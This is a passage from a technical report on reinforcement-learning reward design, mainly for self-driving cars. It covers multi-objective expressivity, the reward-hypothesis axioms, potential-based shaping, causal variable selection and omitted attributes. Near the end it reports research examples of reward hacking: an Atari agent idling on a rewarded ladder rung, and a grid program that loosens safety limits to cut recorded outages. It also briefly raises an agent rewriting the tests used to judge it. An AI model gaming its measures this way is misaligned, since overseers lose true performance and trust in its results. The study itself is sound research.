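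A weighted sum cannot always rank policies by their worst result on any measure. Suppose one policy has an expected return of 10 for passengers and 0 for cyclists, another has 0 and 10, and a third has 5 and 5. Their worst results are 0, 0 and 5, so the first two should tie and the third should rank above them. A weighted sum ties the first two only if its weights are equal, and then the third has the same score.

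Skalse and Abate consider two objectives that use thresholds. One counts how many targets a policy meets, and the other maximises one return while keeping a second above a minimum. Here too, a single reward is enough only when the thresholds do not distinguish between policies. For example, if every policy already respects the crash limit, the objective reduces to maximising progress.

Two assumptions limit what the theorem means in practice: the single reward must use the same states, actions and transition probabilities as the original problem, and it must reproduce the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate show that matching only the best policy is easy in principle. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other makes the policy optimal. But the designer must already know the policy to write this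 reward.

Algorithms seldom find the optimal policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training produces. Their reason is sensible, but the test is strict. A reward fails if it misranks two policies that no algorithm would ever produce, even though the error would do no harm.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. In Harsanyi's setting, each individual in a group has a utility function, and so does the group. Suppose the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual's expected utility is the same under both. Then the group's utility must be a linear combination of the individuals' utilities.

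Theorem 1 replaces Harsanyi's outcomes with trajectories, the individuals' utilities with the separate returns, and the group's utility with the return of the single reward. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and allowed any gamble on them. A reinforcement learning task can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles on them.

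A designer can also apply Harsanyi's theorem directly, with passengers, cyclists and residents as the individuals. If the designer accepts the theorem's premises and knows each group's utility for every drive, only the weights remain to be chosen. One premise is that the designer ranks policies by expected utility, and judging policies by the worse-off group breaks it. In the example above, the policies that favour passengers and cyclists both score 0 by that standard, but a coin flip between them scores 5 because it gives each group 5 on average. Under expected utility, a coin flip between two equally good policies is exactly as good as either one. Someone who thinks the coin flip is fairer than always favouring one group therefore has a reason to reject the premise, and with it the weighted sum.

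### Risk aversion and the running total

Averages may also not be all that matters when a user is risk-averse. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble's average is 5.5. A curved utility such as the square root accounts for this choice, since $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ while $\tfrac12\sqrt{11}\approx1.66$. Could a second reward have a return $G_2$ that is such a curved function of the original return $G_1$?

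Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 rules this out when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, then $G_1=b\,G_2+a$ for some constants $a$ and $b>0$. A designer can rescale or shift the return but can't transform it nonlinearly, which excludes the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists use to describe risk aversion. The discount condition ensures that sequences built from two kinds of step can produce every intermediate total. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition is necessary, but they note that practitioners typically set the factor to 0.9 or more.

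Under a curved utility, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, so the agent may need to remember that amount. But for any Markov reward, some optimal policy looks only at the current state, so no Markov reward can express a task that requires the agent to remember its past reward.

The theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including many that can't happen in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. The state then determines the whole history, so a second reward can reproduce any curve. They consider this exception less relevant because the designer must know the environment in detail and the resulting reward may not work in a different one. The theorem didn't apply to the 10 km route in the halfway example for the same reason, as the car's position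 showed how much progress it had made.

When the state does not reveal the running total of an attribute, the designer can add it. Let $x_t$ be the total up to step $t$, and pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

$$r_t=u(x_{t+1})-u(x_t)$$

Over a drive of $T$ steps the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=u(x_T)-u(x_0)$$

So the return equals the curved utility of the final total, apart from a constant, even though the agent receives it step by step. The terms cancel only if rewards are undiscounted.

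Suppose $x$ is the number of hard brakes on a trip and $u(x)=-x^2$, because each jolt bothers passengers more than the last. The penalties for successive hard brakes are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, so the total penalty is 9 for a trip with three hard brakes and 36 for a trip with six. The penalty at each step depends only on the current count and on whether the car brakes hard, so the reward is Markov once the count is part of the state. It is also linear in a new attribute, the change in $u$, with a weight of 1.

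The same formula works for a utility of several totals at once, including one with interactions between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the most general version. For a history $h$ followed by one more step $t$, the reward is

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

where $h\cdot t$ is the history with that step added. This works for any utility function over histories, but the agent or the designer may need a complete memory of the drive to compute it. A running total is a much shorter summary, and it is sufficient if the utility depends only on that total.

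Whether a reward is linear depends on the attributes chosen and on what the state contains, so calling a reward linear is informative only when both are listed. In the extreme case, a designer could use a single attribute called "change in utility" and express every expected-utility goal with a linear reward, but would still have to find the utility function. Enlarging the state can also make a reward linear, but it gives the algorithm more to learn.

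### Curving each trip or curving the average

A running total helps when the curve applies to each trip before averaging. It doesn't help when the curve applies to the average itself. Suppose one car brakes hard three times on every trip, while another does so six times on half its trips and never on the rest. Squaring the number of hard brakes gives different results depending on when the averaging takes place:

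| Measure | Three hard brakes on every trip | None or six, equally often |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number | 3 | 3 |
| Average of $-x^2$ | −9 | −18 |
| $-(\text{average})^2$ | −9 | −9 |

Only the average of $-x^2$ distinguishes the two cars. Similarly, a curved function of average progress could not distinguish the car that always stops halfway from the one that cancels half its trips, because both cars average 0.5.

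*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective, including both approaches. A curve applied to averages can express some goals that no score for individual trajectories can. One such goal is to make a certain trajectory happen with at least a given probability, with no preference for any higher probability. Giving that trajectory a higher score than the others doesn't express this goal, because making the trajectory more likely would always raise the average score.

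The rules that Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 excludes are all of this kind, since they take averages as inputs. Adding running totals to the state doesn't make these rules expressible as Markov rewards, because the theorem applies to the enlarged state too. A designer should therefore ask whether a limit applies to each trip or to the fleet's average. If the car keeps count, "No trip should have more than six hard brakes" can become a penalty on the seventh hard brake of a trip, but no Markov reward can rank all policies correctly for "The average should not exceed six".

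Subramani and colleagues proved, for every ordered pair of the 17 formalisms, whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can in every finite environment. They found none that was both more expressive than nearly all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines, for example, extend Markov rewards with a finite memory of events, such as whether the car has crashed. They can express some rankings that a curve on the average return can't, and vice versa.

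Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results have little practical use. They prove that a function applied to a single return can express any scoring of trajectories, but their construction gives each trajectory a unique return and then uses an arbitrary function to look up its score. Training on such an objective would be impractical. Subramani and colleagues also consider only policies that depend solely on the current state, and they leave open which of the more expressive formalisms are practical.

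### The reward hypothesis as a set of axioms

The reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture all goals. As stated, it is too vague to prove or refute. Bowling and colleagues made it precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences over gambles on histories. They identified five axioms that these preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to represent them.

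Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two gambles, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

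A strict priority order that puts safety before speed violates continuity. Let A be a fast safe trip, B a slow safe trip and C a crash. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of C, however small, makes the mixture worse than B, and with no chance of C the mixture is A, which is better than B.

Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. In their example, the goal is to maximise a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at 0 or above. Option A averages 0.5 on the main reward and 0 on the second. Option B averages 1 and −1, which breaks the limit, so A is better. If each option is mixed equally with option C, which averages 0 and 1, the mixture with A averages 0.25 and 0.5, and the mixture with B averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the mixture with B is better.

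Whether this reversal is a fault depends on what the limit is for. A regulator who caps a fleet's average crash rate may accept it, because safer trips offset riskier ones in the average. Someone who cares only about the result of each trip has no reason to let other trips reverse the preference.

A goal that penalises the variance of the return is harder to defend. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. But always choosing 1 would give a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse and sometimes better. They use the example to show that such goals require memory, and propose adding the earlier reward to the state. A designer might also conclude that variance is a poor measure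 of risk here.

The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns how the value of what follows depends on the step before it. If $t$ is a step and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two possible continuations, the axiom requires that

$$u(t\cdot h_1)-u(t\cdot h_2)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(h_1)-u(h_2)\big)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. With $\gamma(t)=1$ for every step, this is the pattern of additive independence applied to time, because what happens now must not change how much better one continuation is than another.

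The two cars with the same crash rate and the same arrival rate show what the varying discount adds. Let $t$ be a minor crash, $h_1$ an arrival and $h_2$ no arrival. The people who preferred car A valued an arrival at 0.5 more than staying at home, but at only 0.1 more after a crash. A discount factor of 0.2 at the crash fits their preferences because it reduces the value of everything that follows to a fifth. The people who preferred car B valued an arrival at 0.2 more than staying at home and at 0.4 more after a crash. They would need a factor of 2, which the axiom does not allow, so for them the state has to include whether the car has crashed.

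Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with such a discount represents them. Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky have documented that people's choices often break the first four. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This distinction addresses the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer who has to infer a goal from inconsistent answers.

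### Checking a task in a known environment

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is to always move in the same direction across a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. A reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes it optimal to change direction on the way.

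The same problem could arise on a narrow road where a car may keep left or right when it meets oncoming vehicles, but should choose the same side every time. If a Markov reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal, then either side is optimal at every meeting, and switching between them is also optimal. The reward can rule out switching if the state records which side the car chose first.

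For small environments with known transition probabilities, Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm takes these policies and any that differ from one of them by a single action, and computes how often each policy visits each state. It then looks for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and the others lower returns. These requirements are linear in the rewards, so standard optimisation methods can solve them efficiently.

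Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions. But random sets of policies are not much like the goals people have, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks are inexpressible.

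They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate reach a similar result for what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to the starting point. For any one environment, some Markov reward ranks policies correctly for such a task, but no single reward does so in every environment if the task really depends on what is possible there.

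A driving example is the rule that the car must always be able to stop within the road it can see. A designer can add the tyres' current grip to the state, use it to estimate the stopping distance, and penalise the car whenever that distance exceeds the visible road. The reward is still linear, and the same weight can apply on wet and dry roads. If the designer instead listed the unsafe combinations of speed and visibility in a simulator with dry roads, the list would be wrong in the rain.

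## Choosing outcomes to reward

A list of unsafe speeds from a simulator with dry roads describes how to drive safely only on dry roads, so it is wrong in the rain. A penalty for collisions applies on any road because it measures an outcome people want to avoid. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them" and to justify any exception. Sutton and Barto give the same advice in their reinforcement learning textbook, and add that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of each state's value.

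Attributes that measure outcomes can still conflict. A reward for saving fuel, for example, discourages a car from accelerating, even when that would avoid a collision. If the weights are right, however, the fuel term is far too small to matter here, and any trade the agent makes between fuel and safety raises overall utility. By contrast, a penalty for changing lanes can give a car a higher score for staying beside an erratic driver, which benefits nobody. Knox and colleagues found such terms in most of the driving rewards they surveyed. In one of the surveyed studies, the researchers acknowledged that their racing car did not take the best line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

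### From objectives to measured variables

Shi and Knox turn the rule into a procedure. The designer lists every objective of the task and asks why each one matters. The answers are usually more fundamental objectives, and the designer questions these in turn until the list covers the task. Each fundamental objective then needs at least one variable that can be measured. Their driving examples are:

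| Initial objectives | Fundamental objectives | Measured variables |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Less cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely and smoothly | Fewer collisions, less passenger discomfort | Peak acceleration or jerk, passenger satisfaction |

Designers can avoid some mistakes by asking why an outcome matters. If the reason for avoiding traffic is to save time, a car rewarded for avoiding traffic would make the wrong choice when it took an empty road that takes 40 minutes over a busy one that takes 30. But if the designer keeps asking why, the answer eventually becomes something like "maximise happiness", which nobody can measure directly. The designer has to stop at objectives that are fundamental enough to be worth pursuing and concrete enough to measure.

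Shi and Knox suggest a remedy for each of three common problems. If an objective has no measure, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If an agent could game a measure, the designer can add others, so that the only way to do well on all of them is to behave roughly as intended. If a variable is not observable during training, the designer can use its causes instead. This last remedy needs care, because the causes of an outcome are often ways of achieving it, and rewarding those would break the rule.

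### Legality and passenger experience

Knox and colleagues tried to define attributes for obeying the law and for passenger experience, but finished neither. For legality, they consider using the penalty a driver would incur. Penalties include fines, hours spent dealing with police and courts, and perhaps time in prison, which have no common unit. Penalties also leave out the burden on other people, including the police. If the designer adds that burden, a crash at a red light may count twice, once as a collision and once as part of the offence. The designer also needs a record of the traffic laws and penalties in every region where the car drives.

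Knox and colleagues use a similar pair of attributes, a collision penalty and a repair bill, to show how to remove double counting. Both attributes include damage to the car. The designer can divide the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car, then drop the last part because the repair bill already covers it.

A reward based on fines also encourages the car to break the law whenever the benefit exceeds the average fine. Suppose the fine for speeding is $100 and the police catch one speeding car in a hundred, so the average fine is $1. If speeding saves three minutes and the reward values each minute at 50 cents, the car gains $1.50 and will speed. The designer could instead penalise every violation, but would then have to choose the size of the penalty. Asking why each law matters may help, since many traffic laws exist to prevent outcomes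 that the reward can measure directly.

The obvious way to measure passenger experience is the average rating that passengers give at the end of a ride, but Knox and colleagues object that self-reports are biased and that asking after every trip may be too disruptive. They suggest observing what passengers do later, such as whether they use the service again. This avoids a questionnaire, but the behavior may occur weeks after the ride, and it also depends on prices and competing services. Knox and colleagues remain confident that passenger experience belongs in the reward, but leave open exactly what to measure.

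### Satisfaction in recommender systems

Designers of recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles that each user sees, have a similar problem. Clicks and viewing time are easy to record, but people may watch something for an hour and regret it. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys in which people rate items they have consumed. The ratings contain information that clicks and viewing time lack, although they are still a proxy for satisfaction.

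The main difficulty is that users rate only a tiny fraction of what they consume. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore train two neural networks together. One predicts how satisfied a user is with each item, including items the user never rated. The other, the policy, chooses what to recommend and is rewarded partly for the predicted satisfaction. They tested the method on recorded data and in live experiments on a large commercial platform, and call the results promising.

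The paper's title calls this reward shaping, but this report uses the term more narrowly. Predicted satisfaction estimates what the designers want, so it belongs to the true reward and is supposed to change which policy is best. However, a policy trained on predictions will favour items that the predictor overrates, so the designers need new survey answers about the items that the trained policy recommends.

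*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the problem as largely unsolved. Most existing methods rely on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or data collected in advance. This makes it hard to reconcile rare survey answers with plentiful behavioural data, especially when the system keeps learning while in use. An earlier method, Q2SP, makes learning easier by splitting satisfaction into smaller, more frequent rewards, but each of these must itself be a good measure of satisfaction.

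### Selecting variables with a causal graph

The procedure usually produces more variables than a designer wants to measure. Shi and Knox reduce the number with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The arrows must not form a loop. Each variable has a score, which can be higher for variables that are harder to measure. The designer marks the outcomes that the reward has to account for and looks for the set of variables with the lowest total score that covers them all.

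A variable is covered if it is in the selection. It is also covered if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. The definition applies repeatedly, so a variable can be covered by causes several arrows back. The following graph, with made-up costs, is small enough to solve by hand:

| Variable | Cost | Direct causes | Must be covered |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead | 4 | None | No |
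| Speed | 2 | None | No |
| Hard braking | 4 | Gap, speed | No |
| Trip duration | 1 | Speed | Yes |
| Passenger discomfort | 8 | Hard braking | Yes |
| Brake wear | 5 | Hard braking | Yes |

Measuring the three required outcomes directly costs 14. The designer can look for a lower-cost selection using a result from Shi and Knox, who prove that a selection covers the required outcomes exactly when it includes at least one variable on every path from a variable without causes to a required outcome. This graph has five such paths. Four run from gap or speed through hard braking to discomfort or wear, and the fifth runs from speed to trip duration.

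Hard braking blocks the first four paths at a cost of 4, and trip duration blocks the fifth at a cost of 1, for a total of 5. Without hard braking, the designer would have to block the first four paths with either gap and speed, which together cost 6, or discomfort and wear, which together cost 13. The lowest-cost selection is therefore hard braking and trip duration.

For larger graphs, Shi and Knox convert the problem into one about flow through pipes. Each variable becomes a pipe whose capacity is its cost, and each arrow becomes a pipe of unlimited capacity. A single source feeds the variables that have no causes, and the required outcomes drain into a single sink. The minimum cut is the set of variables with the lowest total cost that blocks all flow, and that cost equals the largest possible flow. Standard algorithms solve such problems quickly. In the example, 4 units can flow through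 gap, hard braking and discomfort, and 1 unit through speed and trip duration. The total of 5 confirms the answer.

If some costs or arrows are unknown, Shi and Knox suggest starting with the required outcomes and replacing expensive ones with cheaper causes until the selection fits a budget. The result may not be the cheapest selection, because the designer may count the cost of a cause twice when two outcomes share it.

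The selection can be wrong if the graph leaves out causes. Shi and Knox note that trip duration and collisions affect each other, and they break this loop by keeping only the arrow from duration to collisions. In a graph of just these two variables, selecting trip duration also covers collisions, because duration is the only cause of collisions in the graph. The selected reward then has no collision term. A complete graph would include other causes, such as visibility and the behaviour of other drivers, and the designer would have to cover all of them or measure collisions directly.

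Even in a correct graph, an outcome covered by its causes may not be linear in them. Suppose a car travels 10 km at constant speed, so that its speed determines the duration. At 20, 40 and 60 km/h, the trip takes 30, 15 and 10 minutes. The first increase of 20 km/h saves 15 minutes and the second saves 5, but with a fixed weight on speed, the reward rises by the same amount both times. A car that always drives at 40 km/h therefore earns the same average reward as one that drives at 20 km/h on half its trips and at 60 km/h on the rest, although their average durations are 15 and 20 minutes.

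Causes can also interact. Suppose two cars each drive at 20 km/h on half their trips and at 80 km/h on the other half, and each crashes once in a thousand trips. The first car crashes only at 20 km/h and the second only at 80 km/h. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the second car's crashes involve 16 times as much energy, but a reward with separate terms for speed and collisions gives both cars the same score.

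Shi and Knox assume a linear reward and rely on its attributes to capture any nonlinearity, but their method selects only variables, not functions of them. A designer who replaces an outcome with its causes must therefore also work out how the causes combine to produce it. Measuring an outcome such as trip duration directly avoids this step, so it may be worth the extra effort.

### Peak acceleration

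Shi and Knox use peak acceleration or peak jerk to measure collisions. A peak is the maximum over the steps of a drive, not the sum. For example, accelerations of 3, 3 and 3 m/s² and of 1, 1 and 7 m/s² both sum to 9 m/s², but their peaks are 3 and 7 m/s².

Shi and Knox fit weights using one value of each variable per trajectory, so that step works with a maximum. For training, the designer can penalise each increase in the maximum so far, as with the hardest jolt. In the second drive, the increases are 1, 0 and 6, which add up to 7 without discounting.

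Peak acceleration may also be the wrong thing to measure. After one hard brake at 8 m/s², any later jolt up to that level adds no penalty. And if a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h without braking, it loses only about 5% of its speed. If this takes a tenth of a second, the deceleration is about 6.6 m/s², less than the 8 m/s² of an emergency stop. A penalty on peak acceleration would therefore be lower for hitting the pedestrian than for braking to avoid them. Recording collisions separately, which a simulator can do during training, avoids this problem.

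### Rewarding the end of the drive

The most direct way to reward an outcome is to calculate the drive's utility when it ends and give the agent that number as its only reward. The utility formula can then include a maximum, a curve or an interaction, such as arriving without a crash. The final state must contain whatever information the formula needs, but the designer does not have to divide the utility among thousands of steps. Language model developers use the same design when they reward a model only for a final answer that a program can check.

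Rewarding only the final outcome makes feedback sparse. A car that decides ten times a second makes 18,000 decisions in half an hour, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them were good. An untrained car may never receive a useful reward. If it picks one of three exits at random at each of 20 junctions, it follows any particular route on about one trip in 3.5 billion. Discounting makes this worse. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward half an hour away keeps less than one part in $10^{78}$ of its value.

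If the collision penalty is at its full value from the start, a car that drives badly will correctly learn to stay parked, and might never get enough practice to become safe. One solution is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one trained to imitate people. Another, which Knox and colleagues propose, is to start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The low penalty is a form of shaping, but it is temporary, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal once the penalty reaches its true value.

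### Potential-based shaping

Some forms of shaping can stay in place throughout training without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell described the classic one in 1999. The designer chooses a function $P(s)$, called a potential, that gives a rough idea of how promising each state is. At each step the agent receives its true reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma P(s')-P(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the task. Over a drive of $T$ steps the intermediate potentials cancel:

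$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T P(s_T)-P(s_0)$$

The starting potential $P(s_0)$ does not depend on the policy. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the shaping terms sum to $-P(s_0)$. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A progress term often has the same form as potential-based shaping but doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Suppose a 10 km trip has a true reward of 10 for arriving, −3 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. The potential is the number of kilometres covered, and there is no discounting.

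| Drive | True return | Progress term kept | Progress term cancelled at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrives | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Crashes after 5 km | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crash scores higher than staying parked if the car keeps its points for progress. Taking those points back at the final step correctly ranks staying parked above the crash. The distance term in *CARLA* lets a car that stops short of its destination keep all the points it has earned on the way.

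Keeping the points for progress may be right if passengers value partial trips, but then progress is part of the true reward, and the designer has to decide how much each stopping place is worth. If progress is rewarded only to help the car learn, the designer should cancel its final value. Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each.

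A shaping term can help even though its sum is the same for every drive. The car receives points within seconds of moving in the right direction, and many algorithms use these points to update their estimates long before the drive ends. For some algorithms, adding the shaping term has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. Sutton and Barto recommend the initial value estimates as one place to put such knowledge.

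### Means treated as ends

A reward for a useful step can make the agent repeat that step forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a very small reward for the step can have this effect. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because of what they lead to.

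The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave has a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number $M$, and then it returns to the common state. A taxi driver could face a similar choice. The driver pays a fee to wait at an airport, earns a large fare by taking a passenger into town, and then takes a long time to find the way back.

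This task never ends, so Marklund and colleagues compare policies by average reward per step. With $M=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the best policy always moves on and averages

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}=\frac{0.19}{1.02}\approx0.19$$

Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1 because fares begin there. Under the designer's reward, an agent that stays there earns 1 per step, while one that keeps moving earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

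To define the mistake in general, let $V_*(s)$ be the value of a state: the extra reward, relative to the long-run average, that an optimal agent collects by starting there. A reward $\hat r$ conflates means and ends to degree $\beta$ if, apart from scale and a constant,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is above 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst policy once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of just over 6% is enough.

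The example is so sensitive because the high-reward state is hard to revisit, and a state that leads to it is easy to occupy even though its own reward is well below average. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it gives the taxi points for reaching the airport and takes them back when the taxi leaves. Waiting there earns nothing extra, and over a long run the gains and losses average out to zero.

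Rewards learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to consider what will probably happen next, but the usual learning method assumes that they judge only what the clips contain. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

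Marklund and colleagues find signs of this in an earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave points for the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, and they leave a more general result to future work.

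### Leaving an outcome out

Choosing only true outcomes does not solve the problem if the list is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a recommender system whose designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue $A$, engagement quality $B$, content diversity $C$ and community well-being $D$. True utility is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents as

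$$A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le100$$

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards only $A$ and $B$. Suppose the system starts with $A=B=1$ and $C=D=7$. These starting values are made up, but they match the high diversity and well-being that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume. As optimisation proceeds, the system shifts resources from the omitted attributes to the rewarded ones:

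| Stage | $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Reward $A+B$ | True utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the reward and the true utility rise together, so the reward would appear to work in early tests. After the halfway stage the reward keeps rising, but the utility falls and ends below its starting value. Since the true utility in this example is a weighted sum with equal weights, the failure comes entirely from leaving two attributes out of the reward.

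When attributes compete for a limited resource, omitting one from the reward has a worse effect than the indifference described in the quotation from Amodei and colleagues, because anything left in the omitted attribute could be used to increase a rewarded one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Passing distance competes with trip time in this way, so a car rewarded only for speed and avoiding collisions will leave cyclists as little room as it safely can.

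By their second theorem, the loss has no limit, roughly, when moving too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable and some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the table is limited because $C$ and $D$ stop at zero. Both theorems assume that more of every attribute is better and uses up more of the shared resource. An omission can also be harmless. For example, the total would stay the same if one unit of diversity could always be exchanged for exactly one unit of revenue.

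One remedy is to stop the agent from changing the omitted attributes, but the designer would have to know what they are and how to keep them constant. The other is to revise the reward regularly. At each revision, the designer rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource used. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $x$ is $1/(2x)$. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so rewarding revenue makes sense. When all four attributes have a value of 5, their sensitivities all equal 0.1, and the designer should stop.

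Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep improving utility if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. The designer must still know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those hard to measure. For a car, engineers might therefore survey cyclists and passengers after each round of training, even if the survey results are not part of the reward.

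### Outcome rewards as proxies

A measured outcome is itself a proxy for what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a program that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing power outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by unsafe sensor readings. The program can therefore reduce the number of outages by loosening the safety limits, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

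They argue that rewards that depend only on outcomes generally carry this danger. A designer can correct a fault after finding it, but a highly capable agent has too many strategies for anyone to rule out all the bad ones in advance. An agent that acts at random is fairly safe by comparison, because causing a disaster on this scale usually takes skill.

Marklund and colleagues support the argument with a bound on how much information a safe reward must contain. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest acceptable average of the true reward. Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best reward that someone could choose without knowing anything about the designer's wishes. Then

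$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\,D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\middle\|\,\bar V+\tfrac12\bar\sigma\right)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the agent's reward $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $D$ measures how different two biased coins are when their chances of landing heads are the two given probabilities. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring it about, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages. The bound grows as $p_{\text{att}}$ falls because the reward has to specify other good outcomes to fall back on in case the first is unattainable.

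The result depends on how large these quantities are. If $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\bar V+\tfrac12\bar\sigma=0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far more in practice. For a program that writes software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. A safe reward might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. They base these sizes on reasoning about the example and do not measure them.

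The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, that the agent then maximises it perfectly, and that good outcomes are no more or less likely to be attainable than bad ones. The most questionable assumption is that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is, because people who dislike one crash also dislike similar crashes.

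Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. For a car, all safe arrivals could form such a group. Arriving at one exact second in one exact traffic pattern may be nearly impossible, while some safe arrival is almost always possible. If $p_{\text{att}}$ for the group is close to 1, the bound in the example falls to about 2.3 bits. The argument is therefore much weaker for a car that can only steer and brake than for a program that can rewrite the tests used to judge it.

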